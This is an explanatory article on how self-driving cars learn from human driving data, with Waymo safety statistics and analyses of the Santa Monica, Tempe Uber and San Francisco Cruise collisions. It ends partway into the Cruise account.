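# Self-driving cars in rare split-second dilemmas, and what human driving data can teach them

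## How cars learn to drive from human data, and what makes a situation hard

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a person. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks such systems by how much they leave to the person. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a press release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, summarizes the scale. A Level 2 system, which many new cars have, steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. A Level 4 system drives with nobody watching, but only under set conditions, such as in certain cities. Level 5 cars, which could drive under all conditions, do not exist. Most of the public evidence concerns one Level 4 operator, Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi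 service to the public in 2020.

Engineers train much of the software in self-driving cars on recordings of people driving. These recordings contain a lot of uneventful driving, few emergencies, and almost no cases in which every option would hurt someone. How a system behaves in such a case, and how much human judgement it learns, depends first on how the training works.

### What the software does

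A self-driving car's software repeats four steps many times a second. Suppose the car is following a cyclist down a street, with a delivery van parked ahead. The software first senses its surroundings, combining camera images with readings from radar and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to identify objects and work out where they are and how fast they are moving. It then predicts what will happen, in this case that the cyclist will probably swing out around the van within two seconds. Next, it plans a path and a speed to match, such as slowing down and staying behind the cyclist. Finally, it acts by setting the brakes and the steering angle. It then starts again with new readings, so it can soon correct a wrong prediction about the cyclist.

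In a modular design, engineers build a separate program for each step. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says this design gives each part a clear goal and lets people trace failures. But engineers may tune the sensing program for its score at detecting objects, which is only loosely related to good planning, and each program passes on a summary that leaves out information the next one could have used. For example, a list of positions and speeds may leave out a cyclist's glance over the shoulder.

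An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a single trained network that turns sensor data directly into driving actions. (Researchers also use the term more loosely. Guan and colleagues include networks that keep inner stages, such as a map of nearby objects, provided that training shapes every stage around the final driving.)

Waymo's approach falls somewhere between the two. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company objects to pure end-to-end networks because people cannot easily work out how they reached a decision. It therefore runs a separate system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and stops those that fail. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest models hallucinate and that a car has no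 refresh button. He was talking about his competitors' designs, which is a reason to discount his criticism somewhat.

### Copying, and trial and error

Imitation learning means training a system to act as human drivers did in recorded situations. Each recording of a driver's situation and actions is called a demonstration.

The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats driving as a prediction exercise. Take a demonstration in which a driver doing 30 mph comes up to a red light and presses the brake gently. The network receives the situation and outputs an action, and training adjusts the network so that its output moves closer to what the driver did. Over N demonstrations, a typical target is to make this quantity as small as possible:

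(1/N) · Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here sᵢ is the recorded situation, aᵢ is the driver's action and π(sᵢ) is the network's action. The expression has no term for safety, the law, or why the driver braked. It weights every moment equally, so one emergency in 100,000 moments gets 1/100,000 of the total weight.

Other forms of imitation learning copy drivers less directly. At a junction, the same camera image can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither, so researchers began to give the network the route instruction as well. Guan and colleagues describe a method called Learning by Cheating, in which researchers trained a "teacher" network on the exact positions of everything around the car, then trained a second network to copy the teacher from camera images alone. All these forms are known to be weak when the car drifts away from what the drivers did, because it soon reaches situations their recordings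 rarely contain.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes imitation and reinforcement learning as the two main routes to an end-to-end system. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The system tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. A simulated car merging onto a freeway might gain points for a smooth merge and lose many for touching another car. After enough attempts, the network favours the timing that scores well, even if no person has ever merged that way. A simulated crash injures nobody, so engineers can stage as many emergencies as they like. But someone has to decide how many points to deduct for each kind of crash, and recordings of human driving don't supply that number.

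Waymo's system started by learning from human drivers, but their driving is only part of its training, and its share of the data has shrunk. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company once relied heavily on manual driving and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. An automated critic flags poor driving in the driverless record, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each case and trains on it. The critic and a simulator also supply the rewards and penalties for reinforcement learning.

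A simple way to test a trained system is open-loop testing, which compares its planned paths with a recording of human driving. For example, a human driver might move half a metre to the left to pass a parked car. The system plans its own path for those few seconds, and the test measures the gap between the two paths. The recording stays the same whatever the system plans. A path half a metre from the human one therefore gets the same score whether the road was empty or the system would have hit the parked car's mirror. Guan and colleagues object that such scores often miss collisions, broken rules and the system's ability to recover from its own mistakes.

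In closed-loop testing, the system drives and each action changes what happens next. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes the behaviour of everyone nearby in that definition. If another car cuts across three lanes and the system brakes, the simulated traffic behind has to brake too. This is closer to real driving, but how close depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The *DriveE2E* (2025) benchmark is a compromise in which the car under test moves freely while every other vehicle follows a path recorded on a real road. The other vehicles move realistically, but they don't react to the test car and will hit it if it stops in their way.

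### Urgent conflicts, unfamiliar scenes and true dilemmas

People use "hard situation" for at least three different things, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

In an urgent conflict a collision is imminent and one response is clearly best, but there is little time for it. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, and the right thing to do is brake. What matters is the response time, the time from the first sign of the hazard to the start of braking or steering. The distance a car needs to stop is

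d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the response time and a the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The first term is the distance covered before braking begins, and the second is the braking itself. At 30 mph, v is 13.4 metres per second. For hard braking on a dry road, 7 metres per second squared is a reasonable value of a, which makes the braking term 12.8 metres whoever or whatever is driving. With a response time of 0.3 seconds the car covers another 4 metres first and stops in about 17. With 1.5 seconds it covers another 20 and stops in about 33.

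If the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the quicker car stops 3 metres short. The slower one hits the pedestrian at the full 30 mph, because its brakes have not yet come on. At 25 metres, the slower car would still hit the pedestrian at about 24 mph.

An unfamiliar scene is one unlike the training data, though there may be ample time to decide what to do. Waymo's example from 2025 is a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that only checks for free space would drive past, while a person would turn around. A more common case is a police officer directing traffic by hand. For both, Waymo uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can describe a scene and reason about it in words. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that word-by-word reasoning can make response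 times long and unpredictable, and a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres every second. Waymo therefore leaves the moment-to-moment driving to a faster network and uses the language model for hints about what the scene means. These hints can help when a burning car is 200 metres away, but are little help when a pedestrian is 20 metres away.

In a true dilemma, every available action is likely to harm someone. For example, an oncoming truck crosses the centre line when there are people on the pavement to the right and the car cannot stop in time. This is the road version of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The car has as little time as in an urgent conflict, but responding quickly is not enough, because it is hard to determine which response is best.

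At 30 mph, a car that starts braking 1.2 seconds sooner has 16 more metres in which to slow down, so it can avoid some collisions that a driver who was slower to react could only redirect. Faster reactions should make true dilemmas rarer, but they don't help determine what the car should do in those that remain.

### Do the systems struggle?

So far, Waymo's self-driving cars have had injury crashes less often than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82% fewer. The difference is larger for the kinds of crashes that urgent conflicts produce. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93, and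 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data. The human injury rate is harder to establish because drivers do not report every crash to the police. Waymo raises the human injury count to allow for the 32% that a federal estimate says is missing, but that estimate is national and may not fit these cities. If the correction simply divides the police count by 0.68, leaving it out would reduce the human rate to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74%. That is still a large advantage, and for serious injuries, where Waymo applies no correction, the figure is 95%.

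Other limits are harder to quantify. The human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver. The comparison leaves out freeways and pools every version of the software. It has no separate figure for deaths, because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for one. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, also reports that nearly half of the company's California miles are driven without a passenger, when there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag went off, which do not depend on anyone being aboard, show the same 82% drop.

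Infobae reports another objection, that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But the age of the cars does not seem to explain much of the difference. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, which is still under peer review, the company's injury claims were 92% below those for all cars and 90% below those for recent models.

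The best outside check is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) that the insurance institute supported. They read the narratives in federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which incidents would have led a reasonable person to call the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

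Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements about which crashes to count were subjective, and they counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo. Their human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not drive at the time. Of the 64 cars that crashed, 31 were empty. The results also do not carry over to other companies, since only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

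Austin is the exception, with a crash rate 3% above the human rate in the paper and 4% above it in the press release. The Austin rate is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which could be far below or far above the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

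Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down edge cases, according to Infobae. Events in November 2026 supported his argument. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways that month, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), from the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, reports that three driverless cars entered a construction zone on November 5, and that on November 6 another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding traffic back.

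Waymo then recalled its fleet. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an informal car-news article that cites the recall numbers, lists eleven incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. According to Waymo, none caused a collision or an injury, so a crash rate would not include them. A second recall concerned police hand signals. In May, a car had stopped for an officer but rolled forward into a collision after cross-traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer.

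Evidence from crash types indicates that Waymo's cars handle urgent conflicts far better than the average driver, but they have also mishandled unfamiliar scenes that a learner might have managed. "Struggle" is therefore too broad a word for their performance. No comparable figures exist for true dilemmas, and driving more miles will not produce useful ones soon.

### How little a clean record proves

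Even if a type of event, such as a true dilemma with a terrible outcome, had never occurred in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that would be far from enough to show that the risk is negligible.

If an event happens at an average rate of λ per mile, and each occurrence is independent of the others, the Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of rare events, which Waymo also uses) gives the chance of seeing none in n miles:

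P(0) = e^(−λn)

The largest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 3.0, so the upper bound is

λ = 3/n

With n at 271.3 million, that is one event per 90 million miles. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so if software did all the driving, about 33,000 such events a year would still be consistent with the record to date. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the true number could be zero.

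A count of zero crashes is stronger evidence when human drivers would have had many crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars have had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag went off, while human drivers would have had about 54. The bound of 3 is far below 54, so that zero is strong evidence. In Atlanta, the cars have had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which Waymo's page lists as a 100% reduction. This is weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had about 1.9, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have none over that distance about 15% of the time.

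Singapore is a more extreme case. The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) reported no injury accidents in 189,300 kilometres of passenger service. The human rate there is 0.37 per million kilometres, so human drivers would average 0.07 injury accidents over that distance. The 3/n bound is nearly 16 per million kilometres, more than 40 times the human rate.

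Fatal crashes are also too rare for 50 million miles of driving to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, and Waymo's cars had none in 50 million. At the human rate, there would be a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

The bound also assumes that future miles resemble past ones, and the freeway ban shows how quickly that can stop being true. Even if they do, showing that an event happens less than once in a billion miles would take 3 billion miles without one, eleven times Waymo's total. Waymo's researchers have tried to avoid needing so many miles for fatal crashes by reconstructing real ones from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and substituting their software for the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced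 the driver who set it off, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

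## The Santa Monica collision of January 2026

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. Within a week, Waymo claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed. Waymo based this claim on a reference driver, a model of a human driver that engineers use as a benchmark for an automated system's response.

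Once the girl was in view, the conflict was urgent and called for braking. But a careful driver might have slowed down before then, and Waymo's comparison leaves out that possibility.

### The last few seconds

The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It was about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning. The car, a Jaguar, had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school on Pearl Street and was now empty. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph.

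Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane of 24th Street at the junction with Pearl Street. The girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She moved towards the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Suburban, a large SUV, stood between her and the approaching car.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. The area around the car's front right headlight hit her. She had come from the left, so she was already most of the way across the front of the car. The car stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the far kerb. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

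The NTSB's preliminary report gives no speed at impact and no timings for the last moments. The 6 mph figure is Waymo's, and it also appears in the company's crash report to regulators, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces. But simple physics gives a rough timeline. If the brakes slow a car at a constant rate a, the distance it needs to go from speed v₁ to speed v₂ is

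d = (v₁² − v₂²)/(2a)

If the deceleration a was 7 metres per second squared, the value used earlier for hard braking, the car would have taken 3.6 metres and 0.7 seconds to slow from 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) to 6 mph (2.7). Stopping completely would have taken another half a metre. These are only rough estimates, because real brakes need a moment to reach full force, but they suggest that the car came close to stopping in time.

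Accounts differ on what the girl ran out from behind and whether she was hurt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its own investigation on January 28, and its opening document says she ran from behind a double-parked SUV (NHTSA, 2026). The NTSB describes vehicles queued at a stop sign, and Waymo mentions only "a tall SUV". Local police said there were no injuries, according to Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026), but the NTSB recorded minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

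The NTSB's version deserves the most weight, because its investigators used video from a school camera as well as from the car. The accounts of her path are also fairly easy to reconcile, since a child who crosses behind a Suburban in a queue does come out from behind a tall SUV. But the difference affects what a driver should have expected, because children are likely to be getting out of cars queued beside a school at 8:30 in the morning, whereas a double-parked car might hide anyone.

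Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB had not determined a cause by early September. On November 9, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision without reporting a result.

### A model of an attentive driver

In its statement, Waymo said that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to its "peer-reviewed model". Waymo did not name the model in the statement, but the description fits NIEON (short for "non-impaired and eyes on the conflict"), the reference driver it uses to test its software.

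Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe NIEON as a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard as it develops. They acknowledge that no human performs at this level all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. This makes NIEON a higher standard than the average driver in the crash statistics.

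The model has two parts. The first determines when the driver reacts. This is harder to define in traffic than in a laboratory, where a light comes on and a timer starts. If a car in the next lane drifts slowly towards the line, when does the emergency begin? *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains the approach behind NIEON, which starts the clock at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. The driver then accumulates evidence until it justifies a response. In NIEON the response time t is a straight-line function of the ramp-up time r, which is roughly how long the evidence takes to become clear:

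t = α + β·r

Waymo's researchers fit the line to data from human drivers. A drifting car has a long ramp-up, so the model allows a slow response. A child running out from behind an SUV has a very short one, so the model driver has to react quickly. The researchers also set a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

The second part determines what the driver does. The model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo keeps whichever gives the best outcome. Kusano and colleagues point out that a person would have to choose a direction and might choose badly. Keeping the best outcome therefore favours the simulated human, but it probably made little difference in Santa Monica. The queue was on the left and the girl was running to the right, so there was nowhere useful to swerve.

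Waymo uses human driving data to set the test its software must pass, whatever the software learned from. Before releasing software to drive without a person, Waymo's engineers run it, mostly in simulation, through a library of conflicts that other road users start. They draw these conflicts from human crashes and near-crashes, their own test driving and expert judgement. The software must match or beat NIEON across each group of similar conflicts, though not in every variation. Scoring each group separately prevents a good overall average from hiding poor performance with, say, cyclists.

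Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, provide the main published evidence of how well NIEON performs. They replayed fatal collisions, as in Waymo's Chandler simulations, but put NIEON as well as Waymo's software in the responding driver's place. NIEON avoided the collision in ten of 16 conflicts, made it less severe in five and failed to help in one. It reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 93% for Waymo's software. The risk was lower with Waymo's software in every simulated collision.

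Kusano and colleagues cite the 84% figure to support NIEON as a benchmark of good driving. The figure does show that the benchmark is demanding, but not that NIEON can predict, to within a fraction of a second, when an attentive person would brake for a particular child. The 14 mph estimate depends on a prediction that precise.

The illustration shows how much the 14 mph estimate depends on timing. Slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres, and slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres. The Waymo car therefore began braking about 2.3 metres sooner than the model driver, or 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. If a real driver had reacted a tenth of a second sooner than NIEON, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph, and if a tenth of a second later, about 16 mph. Waymo's statement doesn't give a range for its estimate.

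An attentive person driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared would probably have hit her harder than the car did, though the exact figure is less certain. NIEON's response would have to be 0.3 seconds too slow for the human driver to have matched the car's impact speed. Even an impact at 12 mph would have had four times the energy of one at 6 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the claim. Scanlon and his three co-authors all worked at Waymo, as did Kusano's team. Peer review of a model also doesn't show whether someone applied it correctly to a later collision. To check that, an outside expert would need to know when the girl first became visible and when the brakes came on. Wessling (2026) notes in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* that the claim is hard to verify because Waymo released no video. The NTSB has video,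 so its final report could settle part of the question.

### Slowing down before anyone appears

Waymo's "same situation" for the model driver includes the same speed, 17 mph. The obvious objection is that a careful driver passing a line of cars beside a school at drop-off time would slow down before any child appeared.

NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the Waymo car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians. The agency noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026), the NTSB is also examining how automated systems anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians.

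Waymo's researchers make the same distinction. Scanlon and colleagues write that avoiding a collision depends on both staying out of conflicts and responding well once in one, but their study covers only the response. NIEON therefore tests reaction, the speed and quality of the response after the hazard appears. It does not test anticipation, which means adjusting to a hazard that may never appear.

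In Santa Monica, a little anticipation would have helped more than the car's faster reaction did. If the car had been travelling at 12 mph and had started braking at the same point, it would have needed 2.1 metres to stop, assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. It had 3.6 metres, so it would have stopped about 1.5 metres short of the girl.

A human driver with ordinary reactions would have stopped in time from 12 mph too, although a car with much faster reactions did not from 17 mph. In Waymo's model, a human driver at 17 mph travels 7.6t metres before braking, where t is the response time in seconds, and then another 1.3 metres before hitting the girl at 14 mph. She was therefore 7.6t + 1.3 metres away when she came into view. The same driver would need 5.4t + 2.1 metres to stop from 12 mph. That is the shorter distance if t is more than about a third of a second, and people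 usually take longer than that to brake.

Even 12 mph is lower than the car needed. If it had begun braking at the same point, the highest speed from which it could have stopped is

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

This holds for any constant braking rate, because the rate cancels out. So at 15 mph, the car would have stopped just short of her.

The speed limit was 15 mph until about 40 feet before the point of impact, where it rose to 25 mph. Santa Monica Next argues that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the known facts don't establish it. The car had just turned out of a junction and may still have been accelerating. On the same braking assumption, it had 8.6 metres between the end of the 15 mph zone and the point where it began to brake, and it would have needed only gentle acceleration to go from 15 mph to 17 mph over that distance. NHTSA is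 examining whether the car kept to posted limits, and the car's data should show this. But the risk to the children did not fall where the limit rose, because the queue continued past the sign.

In its statement, Waymo does not address whether 17 mph was too fast. NHTSA sent the company detailed questions, including how its cars identify school zones and recognize children and groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, every answer is blank.

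Others have defended the car's speed. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs the Autonomous Vehicles and the City Initiative at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and that many people in school zones do not. He adds that the collision would have been a lot more severe at a higher speed. This reasonably addresses whether the girl was worse off encountering a Waymo than a typical driver, but it doesn't help much in comparing the Waymo with a careful driver.

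The objection is that the car should have slowed down in this particular place. It had just dropped someone off in front of the school, on a school morning, and was passing a queue. Driving at 12 mph instead of 17 mph for 50 metres would have added less than three seconds to the trip. A stronger defence would be that a car can't crawl past every parked SUV in a city in case someone is behind it, because passengers would stop using it and drivers behind might overtake dangerously, but the objection doesn't require that.

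This kind of anticipation may be easier to learn from human drivers than emergency braking is. Recordings contain few children running into the road but could contain thousands of uneventful school mornings. If the recorded drivers slowed beside the queue, a network trained to imitate them could learn to do so without ever seeing an emergency. It would also learn from those who drove past at 30 mph. Someone would have to decide which drivers it should copy, and the absence of injuries would not be enough to go on, because a careless driver can also get past without hurting anyone.

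### The imaginary driver in the law

Lawmakers also compare automated cars with an imaginary human, but they do not all include the same skills.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads closed to pedestrians. Its test is whether a "competent and careful" human driver could have prevented a collision, and it provides two models of that driver for deciding this. In the first, when another car cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force. At 17 mph, this driver would travel 8.7 metres before starting to brake.

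In the second model, the driver brakes gently when a gap starts to look unsafe and harder when it becomes critical. This anticipation is limited, because the driver is responding to a vehicle already in view. Neither model was made for a street outside a school, and neither includes a rule for how fast a driver should pass a gap where nobody is visible yet.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its standard in words rather than an equation. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge careless and dangerous driving against a competent and careful driver, and they can consider the driver's speed before the hazard appeared as well as the reaction to it. The standard can therefore take anticipation into account. However, engineers cannot simply run it in a simulator,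 and two experts could disagree about whether 17 mph was careful. The phrase "level of safety" also suggests judging a fleet's overall record, so one bad decision near a school would not necessarily mean that the fleet had failed.

The UN has also drafted wider rules for automated driving, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. They would require manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The standard would again be a competent and careful driver. Manufacturers would have to justify how their cars behave before a conflict as well as during one.

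How an authority classifies the Santa Monica collision could depend on when its test starts. If the test starts when the girl appears, with the car at 17 mph, the collision would count as unpreventable, because Waymo estimates that the model driver would hit her too. If it starts when the car turns onto 24th Street, the collision could count as preventable, because a driver who slowed to 12 mph beside the queue would have stopped in time.

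## Emergency rules that misfired in Tempe and San Francisco

In Santa Monica, the Waymo car braked hard as soon as it detected the girl. In two earlier collisions, the cars detected a person but responded badly, because engineers had set their emergency responses in advance and the software misread the scene. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian another car had just hit, then dragged her along the road.

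### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a spot with no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was approaching at 44 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 28 metres to stop.

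The software used an object's category and recent movement to predict where it would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the category changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and treated it as new. It also treated anything in the category "other" as stationary.

Herzberg's category changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
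|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

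The road's dimensions suggest that she walked about 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk pace. If the software had extrapolated her path from her past movement, about a second of tracking would have been enough to predict that she would enter the car's lane. A human driver can see that something is crossing the road without first deciding whether it is a cyclist or a pedestrian.

A network trained on recordings of ordinary driving could have learned that pedestrians cross in the middle of a block, and perhaps that drivers slow down for them. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's engineers also knew about the hazard, since the company trained its operators for it, but they had not made jaywalking one of the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian. More recordings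 would not have helped much while the software kept discarding the Tempe pedestrian's past positions.

### The one-second delay

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking at more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

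If the car could then avoid the collision within those limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car therefore braked less for a person it could not avoid hitting than for one it could. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because of false alarms. Suppose that an alarm has a probability p of being real, that missing a real hazard does harm M, and that an unnecessary emergency stop does harm F. Braking at once does less harm on average than ignoring the alarm if

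p·M > (1 − p)·F, or p > F/(F + M)

If only one alarm in 100 is real, braking for every alarm makes sense only if a missed hazard is more than 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. Hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph probably is, but unnecessary stops are also risky. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), on a later recall of Cruise's software, warns that a driver following closely may hit a car that brakes unexpectedly.

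Waiting lets the software take more readings, and a phantom obstacle may disappear from them. But at 43 mph the car travels 19 metres during a one-second wait, and waiting is most dangerous when the hazard is real and close.

But the delay probably mattered less than the lost tracking. When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, if it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the brakes needed more than a second to reach full force. If Uber had allowed braking to increase four times as fast, as it later did, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph, with a third of the energy of the actual impact. Avoiding her would have been much easier in the 4.4 seconds before the software registered an emergency.

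Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritize between the systems' commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

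### The operator who was supposed to brake

The operator was looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. Streaming service records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. Even a driver who took three seconds to respond would have braked after about 60 metres and stopped after about 88, well short of Herzberg. The car's video shows her only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres). That distance is generous because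 the officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to see someone, but Herzberg was still visible from far enough away for a driver to stop.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars the previous autumn and rarely checked their in-car video, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. Uber's emergency rule depended on the operator, so its design needed to account for the likelihood that she would be looking away.

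Uber resumed testing in December 2018, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. The software now kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would jaywalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. Its engineers found ways to keep Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The company reported no increase in false alarms, although a false alarm is less dangerous at 25 mph than at 45 mph.

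### A safe stop that became a second injury

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman crossing the road ahead against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

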